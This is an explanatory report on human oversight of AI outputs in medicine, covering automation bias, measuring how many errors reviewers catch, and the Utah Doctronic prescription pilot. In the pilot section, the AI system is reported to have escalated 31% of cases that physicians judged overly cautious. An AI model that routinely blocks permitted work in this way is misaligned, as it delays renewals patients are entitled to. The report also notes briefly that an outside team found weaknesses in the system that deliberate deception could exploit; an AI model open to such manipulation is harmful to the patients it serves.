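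Fluent text could worsen automation bias, because a confident paragraph can read as if someone had already checked it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces this warning to opinion pieces and surveys, and *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible but not directly tested. Automation bias doesn't require fluent text, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed a category presented without persuasive prose.

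Seeing the AI's answer first may be the easiest cause of missed errors to address. A doctor who reads "continue metoprolol" before the notes is likely to look for evidence about metoprolol and may never ask about atenolol. Ghanem argues that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. He cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

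### Which remedies work

The most promising remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance. He hypothesises that reviewers also miss more of a model's errors when they see its verdict first, but says this still needs to be tested directly.

If the doctor has to write a full discharge sheet before she opens the draft, the model saves her no time and the hospital has little reason to buy it. As a compromise, she could list only the medicines that the patient should start or stop, and then compare her list with the draft. Clinicians using the London discharge tool go further and write the passage on medication changes themselves.

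Planted errors could keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. Ghanem bases this proposal on research by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which people monitoring automation became less vigilant when it was consistently reliable, but regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. This indirect evidence doesn't show that doctors who find planted errors will catch more real ones, and they might only learn to recognize planted ones.

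AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in 13 US states in which clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some used a systematically biased AI model, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Suman Pal, a physician who was not involved in the trial, noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that explanations of the model's output did not significantly offset this loss.

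*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for language models. After a misleading answer from the model, physicians' second diagnoses of rare blood diseases were often the same as their first or worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to more than 5,800.

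A model's explanation may not help a reviewer catch an error, because the same system produced both. If the model left the atenolol out of its draft, its explanation will probably omit it too. A link to the medication record would be more useful, because the doctor can check the draft against it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages that support each claim, along with any conflicting sources.

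Reviewers can still miss AI errors after training. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it didn't fully prevent automation bias. The knee clinicians had also seen examples of the AI's mistakes before they started. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with medical students, notes that researchers have done little to evaluate automation bias in early medical training.

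Another approach is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified a range of AI outputs that did more harm than good. In a simulation that assumed clinicians would return to their unaided diagnoses, they estimated that hiding these outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea as a way to stop clinicians from relying on predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients.

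### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task, or at least to recognise a bad result, and relying on AI may weaken that ability. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the system and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

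A fall of six percentage points is worrying because a missed adenoma can develop into cancer. But the study was observational, and the researchers could not rule out every other explanation, such as different patients or busier centres in the second period. The study also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. The two abilities are probably related, since a doctor who has stopped searching the screen herself will be slow to see a growth that the AI fails to highlight.

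Four decades ago, Bainbridge pointed out that when automation is reliable, people intervene less often, but the interventions are harder and people have less practice for them. Ghanem concludes from this that organisations should schedule time for people to work unaided. A hospital could have each doctor write some discharge sheets from scratch every month. This would take up some of the time that the model saves, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

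### How to test a review arrangement

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways to check whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor with a checklist could ask whether the overseers know about automation bias and have had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would measure how many wrong outputs the overseers detect and correctly override while supervising the system for a set period.

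A checklist takes little effort to apply, but an arrangement can pass it and still not work. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of both the Pakistani physicians, who had the training, and the knee clinicians, who had the warnings, even though both groups might have satisfied an auditor.

Empirical tests require people who know how to run and interpret them, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests when the software and staff keep changing. The paper suggests using the checklist first and adding an empirical test where the checklist doesn't give a clear result. For a safety-critical use, it would make more sense to require at least a small empirical test from the start, because the checklist is least informative about how many errors reviewers catch, which matters most.

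The simplest way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant known errors among ordinary outputs. A hospital could take 200 past discharge sheets, insert one realistic error into each, mix them with correct sheets and have doctors review them at their normal working pace. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If doctors catch 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

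The test needs to include correct sheets to measure *f*, the rate at which a reviewer spoils them. Without them, a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A reviewer with a spoiling rate of 0.5% spoils one correct sheet in 200, so measuring that rate well takes thousands of correct sheets. A smaller test could still detect a reviewer who spoils one in ten.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the model's own. A person inventing an error might change 5 milligrams to 500, while the model might leave out a line without an obvious gap. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If doctors miss 45% of the model's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the planted-error test overstates how many of the model's errors they catch. To calculate the ratio, the hospital would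 have to find a sample of the model's real errors by checking its output much more carefully than usual.

A study can also test reviewers on real errors instead of artificial ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without a commercial AI tool. Half of the scans included at least one false alarm from the tool, which is far more than a radiologist would normally expect.

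Doctors may check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, so a hospital could use the periodic blind challenge sets that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. The Spanish guideline rules out planting errors in live work, which would also require a reliable way to remove every planted error the doctor missed.

A detection rate also doesn't explain why reviewers fail. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, with an indicator for each. The last column of the table applies them to discharge sheets.

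| Condition | Indicator | Example for discharge sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted faults when working unaided | Doctors find planted medication errors without any AI help |
| Time | Median review time against the time available, and length of the queue | The hospital compares seconds spent per sheet with what a careful check takes |
| Information | Audit of decision records for missing items | The screen showed medicines from before and after admission |
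| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first, and rate of disagreement | The doctor listed medicine changes before opening the draft |
| Vigilance | Catch rate over time, and override rate against the model's error rate | June's catch rate is no lower than January's |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest | The reviewer's manager doesn't run the AI project |
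| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in exercises | A pharmacist can switch the tool off within a minute |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, and it limits how high the detection rate can be. If an audit finds that 2% of drafts are wrong but doctors change only 0.1% of them, the doctors can have caught at most one error in 20. The override rate is hard to interpret without the audit because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything unchanged may have an excellent model or may not be reading its outputs.

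### Whether required review is only cover

Some critics think that requiring human review does more harm than good. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who studied policies on government algorithms and found that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm, because a person has formally approved each decision.

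Wilson and colleagues note that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. A company may therefore avoid those duties by adding a human reviewer, even one who approves everything. Affected customers are then worse off than with an openly automated decision, because they lose a legal protection without getting a real check.

Green's objection is strong against review that nobody measures. It is weaker as a claim that review can't work, because the knee clinicians corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors and wrongly changed few of its correct answers. Green was also writing about government decisions, such as who receives benefits. The right answer in those cases is often disputed and officials may never learn that they were wrong, whereas a surgeon who operates on a knee finds out whether the ligament was torn.

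Defenders of measured review accept much of the criticism. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer can't exercise independent judgement in practice, and they want organisations to test whether reviewers can change outcomes instead of recording that a review took place. Ghanem, like Baum and Laux, would not count such a reviewer as oversight.

Measurement answers the objection only if a bad result has consequences. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that an organisation set failure thresholds in advance and stop or withdraw a system that reaches them. A hospital might decide to suspend its discharge tool if doctors catch fewer than 80% of planted medication errors. If they catch 55%, it can give them more time or a better screen and test them again. If the result doesn't improve, the hospital should stop treating doctors' approval as a safeguard and keep the tool only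 if it is safe enough without that approval.

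## Reviewing only some outputs, and withdrawing review

A hospital whose model drafts 10,000 discharge sheets may not have enough doctors to read them all properly. In selective review, people read only some of the outputs, which saves time but misses errors in the rest. The loss of safety depends mostly on how the hospital chooses which sheets to review.

### Three ways to choose what a person sees

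The hospital could choose sheets for review by hazard. A doctor would read every sheet where a mistake would do the most harm, such as one that changes a blood thinner, however confident the model is. The hospital can write this rule before it knows anything about the model, and an inspector can easily check it, but the rule doesn't protect patients from dangers that nobody foresaw.

Choosing by uncertainty means the model, or a second program, estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, and a doctor reads the doubtful ones. This can catch errors in ordinary-looking cases, but it misses errors when the model is confident.

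A random sample is a poor way to catch errors, since a doctor who reads 5% of the sheets will see only about 5% of the wrong ones. But it gives the hospital a fair estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, including on sheets she would never have seen under the other two methods.

### What selective review leaves behind

Suppose the reviewed share contains a fraction *c* of all the errors. With *e* for the model's error rate and *d* for the detection rate, as before, and ignoring reviewers' own mistakes:

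residual error rate = *e*(1 − *cd*)

With *e* = 2%, *c* = 60% and *d* = 70%, about 1.2% of sheets are still wrong after review. If doctors read every sheet, *c* is 100% and 0.6% are still wrong. Better reviewers can't close this gap, because 40% of the errors are in sheets that nobody reads. Even if reviewers caught every error in the sheets they read, 0.8% of all sheets would still be wrong.

The value of *c* depends on whether the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. The table shows what happens to 200 wrong sheets among 10,000 if doctors have time to read 2,000.

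| How the hospital chooses the 2,000 sheets | *c* | Errors corrected | Wrong sheets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty, and the model is usually uncertain when wrong | 60% | 84 | 116 |
| At random | 20% | 28 | 172 |
| By uncertainty, but the model is usually confident when wrong | 10% | 14 | 186 |

In the last row, the doctors do the same amount of work as in the first but catch a sixth as many errors. They would have caught more by reviewing outputs chosen at random. Omissions could easily produce this result. A model that leaves out the instruction to stop atenolol may correctly assign high confidence to every line it wrote, and a score based on those lines won't reveal the missing one. The problem matters more for small models on a user's own device, where there may be no doctor to review the doubtful cases.

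Selective review looks better once reviewers' own mistakes are counted. In the earlier example, full review of 10,000 sheets left 109 wrong, including 49 that the doctors had spoiled. If they read only the 2,000 most doubtful sheets and spoil correct ones at the same rate, they spoil about nine, which leaves about 125 wrong if *c* is 60%. That is only about 16 more than under full review, for a fifth of the reading. The doctors might also catch a larger share of the errors they see, since they could spend longer on each sheet and 6% of the sheets would be wrong instead of 2%.

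To estimate *c*, the hospital has to check some of the sheets it normally leaves unread. Suppose careful auditors check 500 of the 8,000 unflagged sheets at random and find five wrong. That suggests about 80 errors among all the unflagged sheets, and if the flagged sheets contained 120, *c* is 60%. But because the auditors found only five errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 26 to 186 errors among the unflagged sheets, so *c* could be from about 39% to 82%.

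### The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing all three methods on patients who are renewing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend specific rules for a company while the company tests an AI product. In October 2025, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI system renews prescriptions.

The contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90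 days or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

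Published accounts differ on two of these points. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients and does not mention classes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state later changed the rule. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The Becker's description is therefore wrong about the agreement as signed but close to the current rule.

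The other disagreement is about phase two. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases.

The move from phase one to phase two is the biggest change for patients, even though physicians read just as many cases. Once physicians review renewals retrospectively, they may not find a bad one until the patient has taken the first tablets. From phase two on, a physician reviews a renewal beforehand only if the case is escalated. The system should escalate a case when it is complex or the information conflicts, and the patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

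### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two physicians agreed that renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it.

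At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would approve about 43 of those, leaving about 22 that neither approved. These 22 are not necessarily dangerous errors, since a physician may only have wanted a blood test first.

The 97% agreement rate may be inflated because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If she had also read the 655 renewals the first approved, she might have questioned some of them.

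Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state's office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. The formula supports that view, because a system that escalates more often is likely to send more of its errors to a physician.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the company needs high agreement to reach the next phase. Under functional safety rules, a reviewer in that position would count as barely independent. Fierce Healthcare also notes the small sample and reports that the state has started an independent review.

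Physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so both could miss the same fact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a dispensing record can show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped the drug. Atenolol and metoprolol are both on Doctronic's list. A patient whose hospital replaced one with the other might ask to renew the old one. If she doesn't mention the change, the AI and a physician reading the same transcript may both approve the renewal.

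Access to the patient's full medical record would help, but the office decided against requiring it. Instead it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any declined. The memorandum argues that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most, including the estimated 22% of adults in Utah without a primary care provider. It adds that pharmacists in most states can already give some refills from dispensing history alone. The comparison is fair, though the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

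The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This could mean that the system is as good as a physician, or that the physicians often disagree, which would make matching them a low standard.

### The licensing board and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, before these results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and that the state had told the board about the agreement only after the system was live.

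The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the programme was already operating safely because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to help assess the data.

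The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, if the company's physicians review carefully. It is a much weaker answer to the board's objection to the later phases, which are meant to let renewals through without a physician's prior approval. The American College of Physicians raised that objection in a letter to the board's chair, saying it was concerned about any proposal to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

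The early safety record gave the state no urgent reason to stop. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

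### Sorting the drugs by hazard

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter rules for the most dangerous drugs on the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had worried about heart-rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and diuretics. The office recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would ask patients about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The system could never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every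 three months after that. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90.

These rules are sensible because they don't depend on the AI recognising its own mistakes. They also cast doubt on the same memorandum's claim that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, since the office demanded blood tests for several drugs that were on it.

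The state has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, which takes the list from 192 entries to 190.

### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its 12-month term ended in late October 2026. In its published answers at that time, the state announced no extension and said any continuation was up to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the office now says it may grant a company up to two extensions.

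*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies in the programme: Legion, Nolla and August AI. Nolla's system can diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it, and the state has set stricter terms. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system stops every time its rules require it.

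Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the 95% standard applied, Doctronic would fail on the first physician's figure of 91% and pass on the 97% figure. The state would have to decide in advance which figure counts.

### How much 250 clean cases prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes rare errors will often get through 250 cases without one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

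(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 250 clean cases, the bound is about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals. With 1,000, it is about 0.3%, or 30 errors. Tests of these sizes can't rule out that many errors, but that doesn't mean so many are likely.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch 70%, the bounds rise to about 1.7% and 0.4%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. The company says that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

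The bigger difficulty is that the cases are spread over about 190 drugs. If patients requested them equally often, 250 cases would include one or two for each drug, and 1,000 would include about five. Five clean cases give an upper bound of 45%, which is too high to be of much use in judging that drug. In practice, common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol would probably make up much of the total, and some drugs might not appear at all.

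An overall figure can therefore hide frequent errors on a dangerous drug. Suppose the drug accounts for one request in 200 and the system wrongly renews it half the time. There is still about a 53% chance that 250 renewals would include no such error, and the company could then move to phase two without having detected a serious fault.

The change to 250 prescriptions per medication group helps with this. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, and if the groups follow those classes, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. Good results for vitamins and hay fever tablets will no longer help blood thinners qualify. But the class that contains the blood thinners has five drugs, including aspirin. Even if the 250 cases were split equally, each drug would have only 50, with an upper bound of about 6%.

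It would make more sense to start from the error rate the state is willing to accept. If it would tolerate one serious error in 1,000 renewals of apixaban, it needs about 3,000 clean cases, or about 4,300 if reviewers catch 70% of errors. For a vitamin, 250 cases may be more than enough. If the state can't collect enough cases of a dangerous drug, it would do better to keep prior review for that drug.

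### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial, a much larger study, provides the best evidence that a health service can safely cut some review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms needed both.

Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading without AI or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and the places the software had marked as suspicious.

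The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Some are new, but others are cancers the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026:

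| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement therefore passed the test, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends to an 18% increase.

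These results support dropping the second reading of lower-scored mammograms in a programme with similar software, women and radiologists. They don't support leaving any mammogram unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every image. They also don't show that the risk score alone made it safe to do fewer readings. The marks on the images may have helped the remaining radiologist find cancers that two radiologists would have missed without the marks, so a clinic that used only the score might get worse results.

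MASAI also used a better measure than the Utah pilot has so far. Doctronic's figures show whether physicians agree with the AI, and both could be wrong. MASAI counted interval cancers, which appear whether or not anyone agreed with the software. This measure requires a large trial and a long follow-up. At the rates in MASAI, a study of 250 women would probably have found no interval cancers in either group, and so would have provided no evidence about safety.

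### When full review should return

Evidence that justified less review applies to a particular version of the system used on a particular group of people, so the case for less review weakens when either changes.

A new model version is the clearest reason to restore full review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found some escalations overly cautious. This might be good for patients, but it would move some cases out of physician review, and the 250 clean cases would have come from the older, more cautious system. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require a return to phase one after any of them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than they faced at the start.

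Some updates can be checked without reviewing another 250 patients. The company could first run the new version on the cases that physicians have already reviewed and have physicians read every decision that changed. If only the wording of a question is different and no decisions change, a short period of full review may be enough. A new underlying model or a lower threshold for approval should restart the count of 250.

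A new population raises the same problem even if the software doesn't change. The people who try an AI prescription service in its first months may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum that it doesn't know how users select themselves. Full review should resume for the new group when the company adds a language, opens in another state or starts to serve nursing homes. It should also resume for new drugs. Doctronic hopes to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, and its record with tablets is little evidence of how well it would prescribe them.

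Drift is harder to notice because nobody decides on it. The model stays the same, but its error rate rises because guidelines change, a new drug interacts with an old one, or patients learn which answers get a quick approval. Random sampling is the main way to detect drift, since a model that has become less accurate without becoming less confident won't escalate the affected cases.

Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases doesn't guarantee a large enough sample. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 1% to 2%, there would still be a 36% chance of finding none in that month's sample. A company with few cases should review most or all of them, while one with a million could sample far less than 5%. The agreement would be better if it specified a number of cases for each group of drugs.

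A single serious injury may justify full review before any trend appears. For Nolla's acne pilot and a similar one in physical therapy, the state requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, pause automatic decisions and return to full physician review. The same rule would suit Doctronic, because its drugs can do more harm than acne cream.

Any such rule needs physicians to carry it out. A company in phase three might employ only enough physicians to read one renewal in ten, and they couldn't read every renewal the morning after a bad update. The company would have to hold back the rest until it found more physicians, and patients could run out of medicine while they waited. Before the state allows sampling, it should therefore ask how the company would staff a return to full review and where patients would get their renewals in the meantime.

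## Captions, translations and descriptions checked before release

Organisations prepare a lot of accessible material before anyone asks for it. A hospital might translate a leaflet into Spanish, caption a video on wound care, and describe a diagram so that a screen reader can read the description aloud to blind patients. If an AI model drafts any of these, someone has time to check the draft, and one check protects everyone who uses the material later. Discharge sheets, by contrast, need a separate review by a doctor for each patient.

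American health regulations require a qualified person to review some machine translations. The main rules on captions and image descriptions instead specify the required result and let organisations decide whether they need a reviewer to achieve it.

### Machine translation in American health programmes

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) lists hospitals, clinics, nursing homes, insurers and state agencies among the organisations covered, along with programmes the federal government runs itself, such as Medicare.

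The language rules, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allow machine translation. But under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), a qualified human translator must review the translation if any of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

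A text is critical if the reader could lose something important by misunderstanding it. For example, an insurer's letter might end a patient's cover and give her 30 days to appeal. If the translation has "30 weeks" instead, she could miss the deadline. A medication instruction such as "stop taking atenolol" must also be accurate.

The condition about language depends on how the English is written, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. It would cover a leaflet on genetic screening and the phrase "keep an eye on the wound", which a program might translate literally. A hospital could avoid it by writing plainer English, but "stop taking atenolol" would still need a reviewer even though it is already plain.

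The section doesn't define "critical" or "essential", so each organisation has to judge its own documents. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, the lawyer Nguyen (2026) thinks that many health care documents meet at least one of the conditions. A hospital could probably machine-translate its café menu without a reviewer, unless the menu lists allergens.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considered going further but, according to Nguyen, declined a request to require human checks of all machine translation. It also declined to make organisations tell patients when they use machine translation. Slator, a trade publication on translation, reported that HHS had refused in an earlier round of rulemaking to ban automated translation because a ban might stifle innovation.

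The rule's reach into speech is less clear. HHS describes machine translation as text-based, while Youdelman and de Kervor also count speech-based translation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* covered the proposed rule, whose definition allowed for audio input or output. A hospital that records a telephone message in Vietnamese would be wise to have a translator check it, since the recording starts from a written script. For a live conversation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter.

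### Who counts as a qualified translator

The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained the rule in a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. A qualified translator must have shown that she can write and understand both English and the other language. She must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary and preserving the tone of the original, without changing, omitting or adding anything. She must also follow her profession's accepted ethics, including confidentiality.

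This definition doesn't mention a degree or a certificate, but the letter warns organisations against relying on employees who merely describe themselves as proficient. A receptionist who grew up speaking Spanish may be fluent and still not know the Spanish for "blood thinner". The hospital would need some evidence of proficiency, such as a test of written medical Spanish.

The definition is more specific than the EU AI Act's "necessary competence", but it describes someone who can translate, which is slightly different from being able to review a machine's draft. A good translator who reads only the Spanish may find it fluent and not notice that a sentence is missing. To catch the omission, she has to compare the draft with the English line by line. The rule doesn't specify this method or set a minimum review time or detection rate. A hospital could test its translators with planted errors,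 as it could test doctors.

The reviewer's workload probably depends on the language. In 2021, Taira and colleagues evaluated Google Translate's translations of emergency department instructions into seven languages. Google Translate preserved the overall meaning in 82.5% of all the translations, but in 94% of the Spanish ones and only 55% of the Armenian ones. One Armenian translation changed advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile. Translation systems have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. The gap between languages is still a reason to test each one separately, and a small hospital may find it hardest to hire qualified reviewers for the languages that most need review.

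### When the translator has to check

The regulation doesn't specify when the review must happen, but HHS treats review after use as an exception. Its example is an ambulance worker who has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help. She may use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation "as soon as practicable".

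That later check can still help the patient. If the program translated "allergic to penicillin" as "takes penicillin", the translator might catch the mistake before the hospital gives her an antibiotic. But the exception doesn't fit material that an organisation prepares in advance, such as a consent form that a hospital has had on file for six months, because the organisation had time to have it checked.

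If none of the conditions applies, HHS advises organisations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter isn't binding, and HHS had decided a few months earlier not to require notice of machine translation. The warning is a weak protection, because a patient who can't read the English original can't tell which line is wrong.

### Where the rule stands in 2026

The translation rule remains in force, although in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the same regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The translation rule is not among the affected sections listed in the Federal Register notice (2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the regulation's protections against discrimination based on national origin and disability. The translation rule is one of the national origin protections,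 and it covers people with limited English.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also bans discrimination based on national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover disparate impact, where a policy looks neutral but harms one group more than others. In July, HHS (2026) announced a rule ending liability for disparate impact. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the rule took effect immediately and applies only to Title VI.

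The Justice Department made a similar change to its own regulations. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* objects that this removes a tool for challenging policies that harm people with limited English. The objection is persuasive for policies that no specific rule covers, such as a clinic taking bookings only through an English website. It matters less for machine translation, because the Section 1557 regulation requires review. A patient who receives an unreviewed machine translation of a consent form can cite that requirement without showing a pattern of harm to a group.

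President Trump's 2025 order making English the official language doesn't change the duty either. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the order applies only to federal agencies and doesn't require them to drop any language services.

Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen reports that Texas requires disclosure when health services use AI, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California clinic can therefore choose between review and a disclaimer under state law, but the federal rule still requires review if one of its conditions applies. A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified translator. It was still pending in the state senate in May 2026.

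None of this gives a deaf or blind patient the same right to a reviewer. A separate section, eCFR's *Effective communication for individuals with disabilities*, requires organisations to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others and to provide suitable aids. The hospital association AHA lists captioning, braille, large print and plain-language explanations among the aids that providers must offer free.

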